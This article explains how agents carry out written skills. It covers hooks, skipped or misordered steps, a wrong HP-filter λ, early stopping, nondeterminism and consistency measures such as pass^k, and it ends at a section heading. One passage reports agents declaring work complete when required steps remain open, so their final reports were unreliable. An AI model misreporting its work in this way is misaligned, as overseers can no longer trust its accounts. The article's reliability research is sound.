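# Reliable execution of agent skills: runtime monitoring, guidance from traces and consistency across repeated runs

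## Agents, skills and the meaning of runtime assurance

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a software tool carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Many developers now give agents skills, which are written procedures for a class of tasks, such as filling in PDF forms or moving a program to a newer framework. A skill can raise the share of tasks that an agent completes, but the agent may still fail a task it completed before, for example by skipping one of the skill's steps. Researchers working on reliable skill execution look for ways to catch such lapses while the agent is still working.

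### The agent loop

*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as a cycle of observation, reasoning and action, in which each action produces the next observation. Suppose a user asks for the correlation between two economic series. The model reads the request and a list of available tools, then writes a command, perhaps one that opens a data file. The model cannot run the command itself, so the software around it, called the harness, runs it and adds the output to the context, which is the text the model reads on its next turn. The cycle continues until the model gives a final answer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used products that work this way. One complete attempt at a task is called a run, and the record of its actions, tool outputs and final answer is called a trace.

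Each action an agent takes depends on everything earlier in the context. *SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for monitoring skill runs, attributes much of the unreliability of agents to this dependence, because small variations early in a run can lead the model to skip a later step or carry it out wrongly.

### What a skill contains

The file format that most agents now use for skills dates from 16 October 2025, when Anthropic published *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). A skill is a folder that contains at least a file named SKILL.md. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires this file to open with a short block of metadata, which must include a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 characters explaining what the skill does and when to use it. The procedure follows in ordinary prose. The specification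 recommends step-by-step instructions, examples and common edge cases, but skill authors may write the procedure however they like. The folder can also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents, and assets such as templates or data files.

An agent loads skills in stages. At startup, the harness puts only the name and description of each installed skill into the context, which takes roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. If the model judges a skill relevant to the task, it reads the full SKILL.md, then opens the remaining files only as needed. In Anthropic's example PDF skill, the instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, so a model that only has to extract text never needs to read them. This saves space in the context, but the model must decide whether to load the skill, which of its files to open, and whether to run a supplied script or write new code.

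*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy for choosing actions, a condition for when it has finished, and an interface through which other software can call it. A tool, by contrast, performs a single operation, and a plan is usually made for one session and then discarded. In the SKILL.md format, the description states when the skill applies and the body supplies the policy, but no field records what counts as finished. Unless the skill's author explains this in the prose, the model has to work out for itself when it may stop.

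The format spread quickly. Anthropic released it as an open standard on 18 December 2025, and Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* lists more than thirty products that support it, including Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. In August 2026 a group with members from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel released a packaging standard, Agent Plugins 1.0. It carries skills in their existing format (Kirschner, 2026, *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*). Google has also joined the project (Google, *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*). Public collections held about 37,000 skills in January 2026. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later counted 2,014,000, but it removed duplicates only within each source, so some skills were probably counted more than once.

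### A running example: detrending economic data

One skill that Lu and colleagues study shows how much can depend on a single step. It covers the detrending of macroeconomic time series, which means separating the business cycle from long-run growth. A typical task asks for the correlation between the cyclical parts of personal consumption expenditure and private fixed investment from 1973 to 2024. The skill prescribes five steps:

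1. Harmonize the data frequency, so that every series has one value per period of the same length.
2. Convert the values to real terms, which removes the effect of inflation.
3. Take logarithms, so that equal percentage changes count equally at any point in the series.
4. Apply the HP filter to each series.
5. Calculate the correlation between the resulting cyclical components.

The HP (Hodrick–Prescott) filter splits a series into a smooth long-run trend and the shorter swings around it. The setting λ controls how smooth the trend is, and the skill prescribes λ = 1600 for quarterly data. The right λ at step 4 therefore depends on what the agent did at step 1. A mistake at either step is hard to spot from the answer, because a faulty calculation still produces a plausible number between −1 and 1. Lu and colleagues observed both kinds of mistake in agents that could complete such tasks correctly.

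### Why loading a skill does not enforce it

When an agent loads a skill, the harness adds the skill's text to the context, alongside the user's request and the history of the run. The text makes the agent more likely to take the prescribed action, but the basic loop does not reject other actions.

WorldBuilder013 and Li (2026), in *HEXIS*, a system that turns skills into programs, put this in terms of probability. At each step the model draws an action from a distribution that depends on the skill document, the task and the history so far, and there is some chance that the action falls outside what the skill permits at that point. Making the model deterministic, so that it always gives the same output for the same input, does not remove the problem, since that one output may itself be a deviation. The risk also accumulates. If ε₁ is the chance of a deviation at the first step, ε₂ the chance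 at the second step given that the first was correct, and so on, then the chance of at least one deviation in k steps is

F = 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − εₖ).

If a model had, for example, a 2% chance of deviating at each step, a run of 20 steps would contain at least one deviation about a third of the time. A deviation need not ruin the result, but this accumulation explains why a model that follows instructions well at any one step can still be unreliable over a long procedure.

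The skill format does little to fix the agent's behavior. Its optional allowed-tools field, which is still experimental, lists tools that the agent may use without asking for approval, but it does not set the order of the steps. Scripts come closer to fixed behavior because a script performs the same operations whenever it runs on the same input, although the model still decides whether and when to run it.

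### How much skills help: the SkillsBench results

Much of the research on skills relies on the benchmark SkillsBench. It contains 87 tasks, which Li and colleagues selected from 400 submissions, in eight domains that include finance, natural science, cybersecurity and office work. Each task comes with fixed data, written instructions, a reference solution, one or more skills, and a verifier, a program that tests the agent's finished work and passes or fails it. The verifiers are deterministic, so the same output always gets the same verdict. This matters for studying repeated runs because a human or AI judge might grade identical work inconsistently. The instructions never name the skills, and Li and colleagues rejected skills that gave away the answer to a particular task.

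They tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running each task three times with its skills and three times without. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness had the highest pass rate with skills, 67.3%, so even the best agent failed about a third of its runs with a suitable skill available.

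Failure to find the skill explains little of this, because agents usually opened the skills and many of the remaining failures came afterwards. The harness also affected how much the skills helped. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43.0% of runs in Claude Code and 42.1% in OpenHands. With the same skill files in both, it passed 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. This is some evidence that changing the software around a model can improve how it uses a skill.

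On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills than without. One of these, econ-detrending-correlation, is probably the task behind the running example, and its pass rate fell by 5.6 points. Each task had 54 runs per condition (18 combinations with three runs each), so this drop amounts to three runs and could easily be chance. The largest drop on any task, 7.4 points, amounts to four runs. However, Li and colleagues compared traces from the two conditions and found some skills that prescribed a more elaborate procedure than the task needed or steered the agent away from a better default approach.

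The headline gain was also measured under favorable conditions, since people had picked suitable skills for every task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), the design for a newer benchmark, points out that a deployed agent has to choose from whatever library its user has installed. Li and colleagues also did not test whether other text of similar length would have produced part of the gain. Comparisons between papers need care because the task set has changed. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), earlier studies used versions with 85 or 86 tasks, and some tasks that stayed in the set now have different instructions or skills. This is why some papers, including the survey by Jiang and colleagues, cite a gain of 16.2 points, while the current figure is 16.6.

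### Hooks: where outside code can step in

Software that checks a run in progress needs access to the loop. Claude Code and Codex provide this access through hooks, which are points where the harness pauses and calls code the user has supplied. Both offer many hooks, but three matter most for following a skill.

The first, PreToolUse, fires after the model has proposed an action and before the harness executes it. The hook code receives the tool's name and input, and it can block the action and give the model a reason. For the detrending skill, a hook could block commands that apply the HP filter until the agent has harmonized the data. In Codex, the code can also allow the action and add a note for the model, or rewrite the command.

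PostToolUse fires once the tool has returned a result. Code that runs at this point can warn the model that something looks wrong, but as OpenAI's *Hooks* notes, it cannot undo what the tool has already done. The agent can still recalculate a miscalculated column after a warning, but a warning about an email it has just sent comes too late.

The Stop hook fires when the model is about to end its turn. In Claude Code, the hook code can make the model continue, for instance because a required step is missing. This partly makes up for the lack of a completion field in the skill format, if someone has written down which steps the skill requires.

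OpenAI describes the PreToolUse hook as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because an agent can often do equivalent work through a tool path that the hook does not cover. Anthropic explains in the Claude Code documentation that when a hook crashes or times out, the action still goes ahead on most events. Developers can reverse this default for many hooks, but the setting has no effect on Stop hooks. Hooks are also harder to move between products than skills are. Agent Plugins 1.0 left them out of its portable format because, Kirschner writes, there is no agreement yet across products on how hooks behave or how to secure them. A team that builds a monitor for one harness may therefore have to adapt it for another.

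### Runtime assurance and three separate questions

Lu and colleagues call their approach runtime assurance, which for skills means checking a run against the skill's requirements while it is under way and intervening when it departs from them. A verifier checks the result after the run ends, while better training and clearer skill documents are changes made before it starts. Safety guardrails do operate during a run, but they check for actions that a policy forbids, and an agent that picks the wrong λ has broken no safety rule. The word "assurance" should not suggest a guarantee, because the check depends on hooks with the gaps just described.

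To judge whether runtime assurance works, it helps to keep three questions apart.

One genuine success with the skill is enough to show that an agent is capable of the task. Lu and colleagues address only such cases. They intend their system to help an agent repeat what it can already do, and do not expect it to make up for a model that lacks the ability.

Adherence is the usual term for how closely an agent follows a skill's procedure, measured as the share of the skill's applicable requirements that a run satisfies. Measuring it requires a trace, since the final output may not show how the agent reached it. An agent can succeed without adhering to the skill, for example by computing the right correlation with a valid method that the skill never mentions. It can also follow every step of a skill that contains an error and get the wrong answer.

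Only repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent succeeds every time, and an average pass rate can hide the answer. An agent that passes 50% of its runs on a benchmark might always pass half of the tasks and always fail the rest, or it might pass every task on about half of its attempts. In the first case, the agent probably lacks some ability or has some faulty skills, and reminding it to follow the steps may not help much. In the second, the agent has already shown that it can do every task, and a monitor that catches its lapses could in principle prevent many of its failures.

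## How skill runs go wrong

A run with a skill can fail at several points. The agent may never open the skill, or may open it and then solve the task some other way. If it follows the procedure, it may still skip a step, use a wrong setting or stop before the end. These failures need different remedies. For example, an instruction to load the skill won't help an agent that reads the correct value of λ but uses a different one.

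### The agent never opens the skill

The model has to decide whether to open a skill based only on its name and description. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that, on SkillsBench tasks, Claude opened all the skills supplied for a task in only 49% of runs, and in 31% when the library also contained irrelevant skills. Claude's pass rate was 55.4% when it was explicitly told to load the skills, and 51.2% when it decided for itself. The gap is modest given how many runs missed a skill, perhaps because many of those runs opened some of the skills or did not need them all.

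How often agents open the skills available to them varies widely between models. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave agents 83 skills for finding security flaws in blockchain programs, but didn't instruct them to use the skills. Codex with GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 13, and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 in none. The model seems to matter more than the harness, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro also opened no skills when run in the same Codex harness as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 found 97 of 120 known flaws with the skills available and 79 without them, by far the largest gain in the study. Opus 4.8 found 64 with the skills available and 62 without them, even though it never opened one, so differences of a few flaws are probably noise.

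The wording of the description also matters. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) reports that an agent not told to load a particular skill never opened it in 75 runs on one benchmark, while on another benchmark skills were loaded in 21 to 79 of 120 runs, depending on the skill. An agent may also open the wrong skill, or several at once. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that agents choosing from a large pool often inspected several candidates instead of keeping to the one that matched the task.

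Agents may be missing skills less often. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), which tests more recent models, agents read a skill in at least 93% of runs. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 5.5 at its lower effort settings did not read the skill in 4% to 7% of runs, and it passed only 16% to 18% of those runs. Not reading the skill may not have caused the failures, because the model may be more likely to overlook a skill when the task is unusual or hard.

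None of these figures measures how stable the choice is when a user repeats an identical request. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Roulette*, plan to measure this with 20,400 runs. Their paper is a registered report, with hypotheses and statistical tests fixed before data collection, so it has no results yet. The agents will work on a small web server from an earlier study protocol, using newly written tasks and skills. Each of the four tasks has one matching skill, and the other three tasks' skills serve as distractors. Claude Code, Codex and two open-source harnesses will each run both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A skill counts as invoked if a tool call returns at least part of its SKILL.md file.

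Before the main experiment, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 must open the right skill in all 60 runs of every task. An agent with a true rate of 95% would pass less than 5% of the time, so passing is good evidence of a rate above 95%. Lee and colleagues will then vary one thing at a time, such as the detail in the description, the number of installed skills (up to 140) or the wording of the task. Most conditions will get only ten runs, which is enough to detect large effects but not small ones. Against a baseline of 60 out of 60, a drop to nine out of ten would not be statistically significant.

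When a job needs several skills, even a moderate miss rate can make it unlikely that the agent opens them all. Lee and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens each of four skills independently with probability 0.6. It opens all four in only about 13% of runs (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13).

### The agent opens the skill but does not use it

*OpenSkillEval* (2026) found that agents read the relevant skill file in about 48% of sampled cases when they were not told to use the skill. Telling them to use it raised that share and made them open the file earlier, but they still had considerable freedom in how they carried out the task.

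In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) studied what happens after a skill enters a model's context. They ran 17 models on short programming and mathematics problems, once with access to a small skill library and once without. Whenever a model searched the library, the software added the full text of the three best matches to its context. Of the n problems on which a model retrieved skills, they counted those it solved only with the library (b) and those it solved only without it (c). They calculated the effect of retrieval as (b − c)/n.

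For DeepSeek-V3.2, b was 8, c was 45 and n was 233, an effect of −15.9 percentage points. The model retrieved skills for nearly every problem (97.5% to 100%, depending on the problem set), but by two measures most of its answers did not make good use of them. An automatic search for skill names and code patterns found signs of the skills in only 15% to 19% of answers, though it can miss a skill that shaped the approach without leaving recognizable code. GPT-5.5 reviewed the same runs and classified 89 of the 233 (38%) as using the skills appropriately.

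DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite together had 85 cases in which they solved a problem without the library but failed it with the library. GPT-5.5 found no sign that the answer used the skill in 64% of these cases for DeepSeek and 73% for Gemini. This does not establish that ignoring the skill caused the failures, because such answers were also common among successes. Of all Gemini runs with a retrieval, 78% showed no clear use of the skill. Human annotators checked 50 of the 85 cases and agreed with GPT-5.5's labels 84% of the time on whether an answer engaged with the skill at all, but less often on finer categories.

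The effect also stayed negative when Cho and Park replaced the skills with uninformative filler text, at −10.2 points for DeepSeek and −5.0 for Gemini, so some of the harm seems to come from the search itself or the extra text rather than from the skills' advice. Most of the 17 models are old or small, and the problems need a single answer, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current agents perform on long tasks. Some models benefited, including Qwen3-235B, which gained 15.5 points on one programming benchmark. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat a log entry for a loaded skill as proof that the agent followed it.

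### A step is skipped or taken out of order

An agent that does follow a skill can still skip part of it. In the first of two detrending failures that Lu and colleagues describe, Claude Code had already found the correct correlation between personal consumption and private fixed investment. When they repeated the request, some runs failed because the agent skipped the first step, which was to harmonize the frequency of the two series.

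The agent can complete the later steps without noticing. Suppose one series is monthly and the other quarterly. A program can still take logarithms of both, filter both and match the dates they share, but λ = 1600 separates trend from cycle at a different point in monthly data than in quarterly data. The program still prints a correlation, even though the two cyclical components are not comparable.

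Taking steps in the wrong order can do similar damage. If the agent filters the series before removing inflation, price changes affect the split between trend and cycle, and adjusting the result afterwards does not undo this. Steps that apply only under some condition are also easy to miss. WorldBuilder013 and Li give the example of a skill that requires a revision after a failed check. The model detects the failure but reports it to the user instead of making the revision.

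### A step is done with the wrong value

In the second detrending failure, the agent used the wrong parameter value but skipped no step. After Lu and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning or the expected answer, the agent applied the HP filter with λ = 100, the usual value for annual data, instead of the prescribed 1600. They name the agent as Codex here, although they introduce both cases as Claude Code.

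The filter's formula shows why this changes the answer. For a series y, the filter chooses the trend τ that minimizes

Σ (yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ [(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]².

The first sum penalizes distance between the trend and the data, and the second penalizes changes in the trend's slope. A smaller λ puts less weight on the second penalty, so the trend follows the data more closely and leaves less for the cycle. On quarterly data with λ = 1600, the filter assigns most of any swing shorter than about ten years to the cycle. With λ = 100, that boundary falls to about five years, and much of a typical business cycle ends up in the trend.

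The rewording may not have caused the mistake, since agents also vary between runs of an identical request, as the first case shows. Testing whether it did would take repeated runs of both versions. Lu and colleagues also do not count how often each kind of error occurs, but they report that, on new tasks for this skill, agents without their monitor succeeded between 61% and 83% of the time, depending on the model.

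Wrong values can also come from the skill document itself. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) reports cases in which an agent copies a default from an example that does not fit the task.

### The agent stops too early

In many harnesses, the model's output determines when a run ends. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys how agent frameworks handle this. Some use a special "finish" tool, while others, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, treat a text reply with no tool call as the final answer. Under the second rule, a progress update with no tool call can accidentally end the run.

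*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a very similar case. An agent built on qwen3.7-max had a research task with several stages. It wrote a hypothesis, announced that the first stage was complete and said it was ready for the next instruction. The run ended after four turns and about 65 seconds, before the agent had written any experiment code, and scored zero.

Early stopping can be a common cause of failure on long tasks. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, recorded 1,053 incomplete runs. In 744 of them (71%), the agent called the finish tool while required work was still open. Agents also often reported that a case was complete when it was not, so their final reports were unreliable. Raising the step limit would not help an agent that stops well before reaching it.

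The benchmark's main explanation is that these agents failed to work out what the case required, so carelessness was not always why they stopped. Two models could usually carry out a verified plan when given one. A good skill supplies such a plan, so the 71% figure may not apply to agents that have a good skill.

Models differ a great deal in when they stop. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), which asks agents to write whole software projects, a Qwen3 thinking model signalled that it was finished within 100 turns on 49% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did. GPT-5 had the opposite problem on 84.5% of tasks, where it never called the finish tool. These models are now old, but the contrast suggests that a check on stopping will help some agents much more than others.

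### Why identical requests take different paths

A language model produces text one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which in theory makes every run the same.

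In practice, runs can differ even at temperature 0. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found this in a study of 60,000 runs on a benchmark of real software bugs, using three models and two harnesses, with each setup repeated ten times. One reason is that computers round numbers, so adding the same values in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can change with the hardware, or with how a server groups requests that arrive at the same moment. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that slight difference can change which one the model picks.

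Setting the temperature to 0 makes repeated runs diverge later but doesn't stop them from diverging. For a model called DeepSWE-preview, two runs of the same task typically differed from the 5th token onward at the normal temperature and from the 56th at temperature 0, both within the first 1% of a run. In one of the harnesses, the model also fixed fewer bugs at temperature 0 (20.4%) than at the normal temperature (31.4%).

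Tools add further variation, even if the model behaves identically. A web search may return different pages an hour later, and a slow program may time out in one run and finish in the next. SkillsBench avoids some of this by supplying fixed data, but an agent that downloads economic series from a statistics office may get revised figures in a later run.

Small differences can grow because each new token depends on everything already in the context. Bjarnason and colleagues compare two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 that had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Their first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run planned to search for the class and the other to look through the source code. The first run searched a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole folder, so it saw more of the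 surrounding code, and it solved the task.

### How small risks add up

In compact form, the formula of WorldBuilder013 and Li for the chance of at least one deviation in K steps is

F_K = 1 − ∏ₜ₌₁ᴷ (1 − εₜ),

where εₜ is again the chance of a first deviation at step t. If this chance is 1% at every step, then F₃₀ = 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26% and F₁₀₀ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. To keep the total below 10% over 100 steps, the agent would need a risk of about 0.1% per step.

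The constant 1% is a simplification, since real procedures have easy and hard steps. In the formula, εₜ can vary by step. Fixing one especially risky step with a monitor or a clearer instruction may therefore help more than a small improvement to every step.

F_K also differs from the chance that the task fails, because a run can deviate and still succeed. An agent may notice a mistake and repair it, for instance by plotting the two series, seeing that their dates do not match and going back to harmonize them. Some deviations, such as reading an extra file, do not affect the result, and others replace the prescribed method with one that works equally well. How often a deviation leads to failure depends on the task and on how strict the verifier is.

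### Drift over the course of a run

The formula stops at the first deviation, so it doesn't show whether one deviation makes another more likely. Wilson Lee studied this in *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), using existing runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use everyday and professional software. Each of 22 models had attempted 108 tasks three times. Lee focused on 515 model-task pairs in which some runs succeeded and others failed. Comparing runs within a pair keeps the model and task difficulty constant.

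For each task, Lee defined a standard path as the set of tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs. To avoid circularity, the calculation leaves out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. If T is the set of tools that a run used and C is the standard set, the run's closeness to the path is

A = |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|,

the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. A run that uses three of four standard tools and one other tool scores 3/5, or 0.6.

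Successful runs scored on average 0.06 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task. Lee found no statistically significant gap between the two groups after 10%, 25% or 50% of a run, and only a small gap at 75%. Lee also found that after a call to a tool outside the standard set, the chance that the next call was also outside it was about 41%, which is 22.7 percentage points above the baseline of 18.1%. The increase was 24.7 points in failed runs and 20.7 in successful runs, so successful runs also drifted, and often recovered.

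Lee concludes that failures build up gradually and that a single early mistake does not usually decide the outcome. The data fit this account but do not rule out others. Off-path calls may cluster because an agent that picks an unusual tool needs several calls to finish what it started, not because the first call pushes the agent further off course. Lee also acknowledges that some unmeasured feature of a run could both keep it close to the path and make it succeed.

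The measure is also coarse, because it records only tool names. In the Django example, both runs began with the same command-line tool and differed only in what they asked it to search. Those opening calls would look identical on Lee's measure, although they led to opposite results. An agent that runs its whole detrending calculation in Python would get the same score with λ = 100 as with λ = 1600. A run may therefore have already gone wrong in its first half even if the measure shows no gap there.

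The study also did not test agents with skills or intervene in any runs. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs furthest from the standard path three quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes the restarted runs would stay as close to the path as successful runs do.

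## How consistency across runs is measured

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times. Agent A always passes eight and always fails the other two. Agent B passes each task 80% of the time. Both have an average pass rate of 80%, but a user of agent A can learn which two tasks to do by hand, while a user of agent B has to check every result. Several measures can distinguish such agents, though each is incomplete.

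### pass@k and pass^k

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a task has a chance p of success and its runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

A benchmark reports the average of these values over its tasks. Agent A has a pass^5 of 80%, since eight tasks contribute 1 and two contribute 0. Agent B has a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Agent B scores higher on pass@5, reaching almost 100% while agent A stays at 80%.

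pass@k suits work where someone can test several attempts and keep a good one, as programmers often can. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced pass^k for work that has to succeed every time. An economist who runs the detrending skill every quarter and does not check the answer depends on pass^k.

Researchers have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Raising the average pass rate of 80% to the fifth power would give 33% for both agents, but pass^5 is 80% for agent A and 33% for agent B. These are the highest and lowest values possible with that average.

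Nobody can observe p directly. Researchers run a task n times, count the successes c, and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and equals 0 when b is larger than a. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If a task passes 8 of 10 runs, the estimate of pass^5 is C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) = 56/252, or about 22%.

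The counting formulas are right on average for any n of at least k. Putting the observed pass rate into pᵏ instead, which would give 33% here, produces estimates that are too high on average. Observed pass rates vary around the true rate, and raising them to the power k creates a larger error when they are too high than when they are too low by the same amount. For pass@k, the same shortcut gives results that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows. With n = k = 5, however, the counting formula gives every task either 0 or 1 on pass^5, so its estimates are noisy.

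All of this assumes independent runs, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows how shared conditions can break that assumption. Suppose a task needs an online data service that works on 80% of days. Five runs on the same day will all pass or all fail, so pass^5 is 80%, whereas five runs on different days would give 33%. An unreliable task can therefore look perfectly consistent if a researcher does all the runs in one afternoon. The paper suggests comparing the measured values with those expected from independent runs, and inspecting the runs if the gap is large. Researchers have to make this comparison one task at a time, because differences in difficulty between tasks produce a similar gap in a benchmark average.

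### Outcome, trajectory and resource consistency

pass^k mixes ability with consistency. Agent A behaves identically every time, yet its pass^5 cannot exceed 80%. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, separates the two by dividing pass^k by the average pass rate. With k = 5, agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.41. An agent that always passes one task in ten and always fails the rest would also score 1.

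Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define four consistency scores that run from 0 to 1. The one closest to pass^k is outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that passed. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that passes half of its runs scores 0. Agent A scores 1.0 and agent B scores 0.36. Since an agent that fails everything also scores 1, the number means little without the pass rate beside it.

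Trajectory consistency compares what the agent did on the way. One version uses action frequencies. It calculates what share of a run's actions belongs to each type, such as searching or editing, and compares every pair of runs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of shares P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, this is

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The consistency score is 1 minus the average divergence between runs. The divergence is 0 when two runs use the same types of action in the same proportions and 1 when they have no type of action in common.

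The other version compares the order of actions by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one run's list of actions into another's, then dividing by the length of the longer list. Again the score is 1 minus the average. Suppose one run carries out the five detrending steps in order, while another converts the data to real terms only after applying the HP filter. If the log records each step as its own type of action, the two runs score 1 on frequencies. They score 0.6 on order, because turning one list of five actions into the other takes one deletion and one insertion.

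Neither version checks the details within an action, nor does Lee's measure of closeness to a standard path, so a wrong λ goes unnoticed. Different paths may also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with several ways to solve a task may cope better with obstacles, and they suggest leaving these scores out of the overall rating where such flexibility is useful.

Resource consistency measures how much an agent's use of resources, such as money, time or API calls, varies across runs of a task. For each resource, it divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean. The score is e^(−x), where x is the average of these ratios. If every resource has a standard deviation half as large as its mean, the score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. The calculation uses only successful runs, so that runs that fail early are not mistaken for efficient ones. An agent that uses too much of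 every resource still scores 1 if it uses the same amounts each time.

### Why a steady benchmark score can hide unstable tasks

Many papers report the standard deviation of the whole benchmark score over several rounds, where a round is one run of every task. If the runs are independent, this deviation is

σ = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / T,

where pᵢ is the chance of passing task i and T is the number of tasks. For agent A it is 0. For agent B it is 12.6 percentage points on ten tasks, but on 500 tasks of the same kind it would be only 1.8 points. Each task would be as unreliable as before, but lucky and unlucky results would largely cancel out.

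The study of software bugs by Bjarnason and colleagues shows this in practice. The table compares two of their results, each from ten rounds of 500 tasks, with what type A and type B agents would score at the same average pass rate. A type A agent always passes or always fails a given task, while a type B agent has the same chance of passing every task.

| Setup and measure | Type A | Measured | Type B |
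|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym (34.4% average): pass@5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% |
| pass^5 | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Standard deviation of the score | 0 | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent (63.5% average): pass@5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% |
| pass^5 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| Standard deviation of the score | 0 | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |

Both agents fall between the extremes. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is the chance that five runs of a task include both successes and failures. For DeepSWE-preview this is about 37%, even though its overall score barely changes from round to round.

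A small deviation can therefore occur when many tasks are unstable, or when an agent fails the same tasks every time. The deviation also shrinks as the pass rate nears 100%, because the term p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% to 0.16 at 80%, 0.05 at 95% and 0 at 100%. On 30 equally hard tasks, raising the pass rate from 80% to 95% would by itself cut the deviation from 7.3 to 4.0 points. Anyone claiming that a monitor makes an agent steadier, as well as more successful, has to allow for this effect. Lu and colleagues use this kind of deviation on 30 requests per skill. Their values are mostly lower than they would be if every request had the same chance of passing, which suggests that many requests had the same outcome every time.

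Using few runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. With K runs per task and a true outcome consistency of C, the average measured value is

C + (1 − C)/K.

Rabanser and colleagues use five runs, so on average agent B would score about 0.49 instead of 0.36, and an agent with a 50% chance of passing each task would score 0.2 instead of 0. Five runs can never split evenly between passes and failures, and sometimes they all have the same result, so the second agent looks more consistent than it is. This bias does not change the expected ranking of agents with the same number of runs, but it distorts comparisons between studies that used different numbers. Figures from early preprints of the paper need extra care because the outcome consistency calculation stated there contained a mistake.

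### How many runs and tasks a comparison needs

A team that wants to know whether a monitor has improved an agent must separate a real gain from chance. Within each setup that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A gain of two or three points between two single rounds could therefore easily be noise. They calculate the number of rounds that each agent needs as

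n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]²,

where Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At the median deviation they observed, 1.5 points, detecting a difference of two points takes 9 rounds per agent, and detecting one point takes 36. Two rounds are enough for a difference of five points.

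These figures apply to a benchmark of 500 tasks. A smaller benchmark has a larger σ, and the number of rounds needed grows with σ². With 30 tasks that each pass 80% of the time, detecting even a five-point difference takes 34 rounds per agent.

More runs give a better estimate of an agent's average, but they do not make the agent more consistent. Du and Pinckney (2026) therefore distinguish two numbers in *Trace2Skill*, a system that refines skills for chip design. The first, σ, measures how much results vary between runs. The second, σ/√R, is the uncertainty of the average over R runs, which shrinks as R grows.

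Extra runs also cannot replace extra tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from all the tasks an agent might face. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average pass rate is

(τ² + w/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of the true pass rates between tasks, and w is the average of p(1 − p) within tasks. For agent A, τ² is 0.16 and w is 0. For agent B, the values are the other way round. With one run of each of the ten tasks, both estimates have a standard error of 12.6 points, so a single round cannot tell the agents apart. With five runs of each task, agent B's standard error falls to 5.7 points. Agent A's stays at 12.6, because rerunning the same ten tasks reveals nothing about which other tasks it would fail.

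### What counts as a repeat

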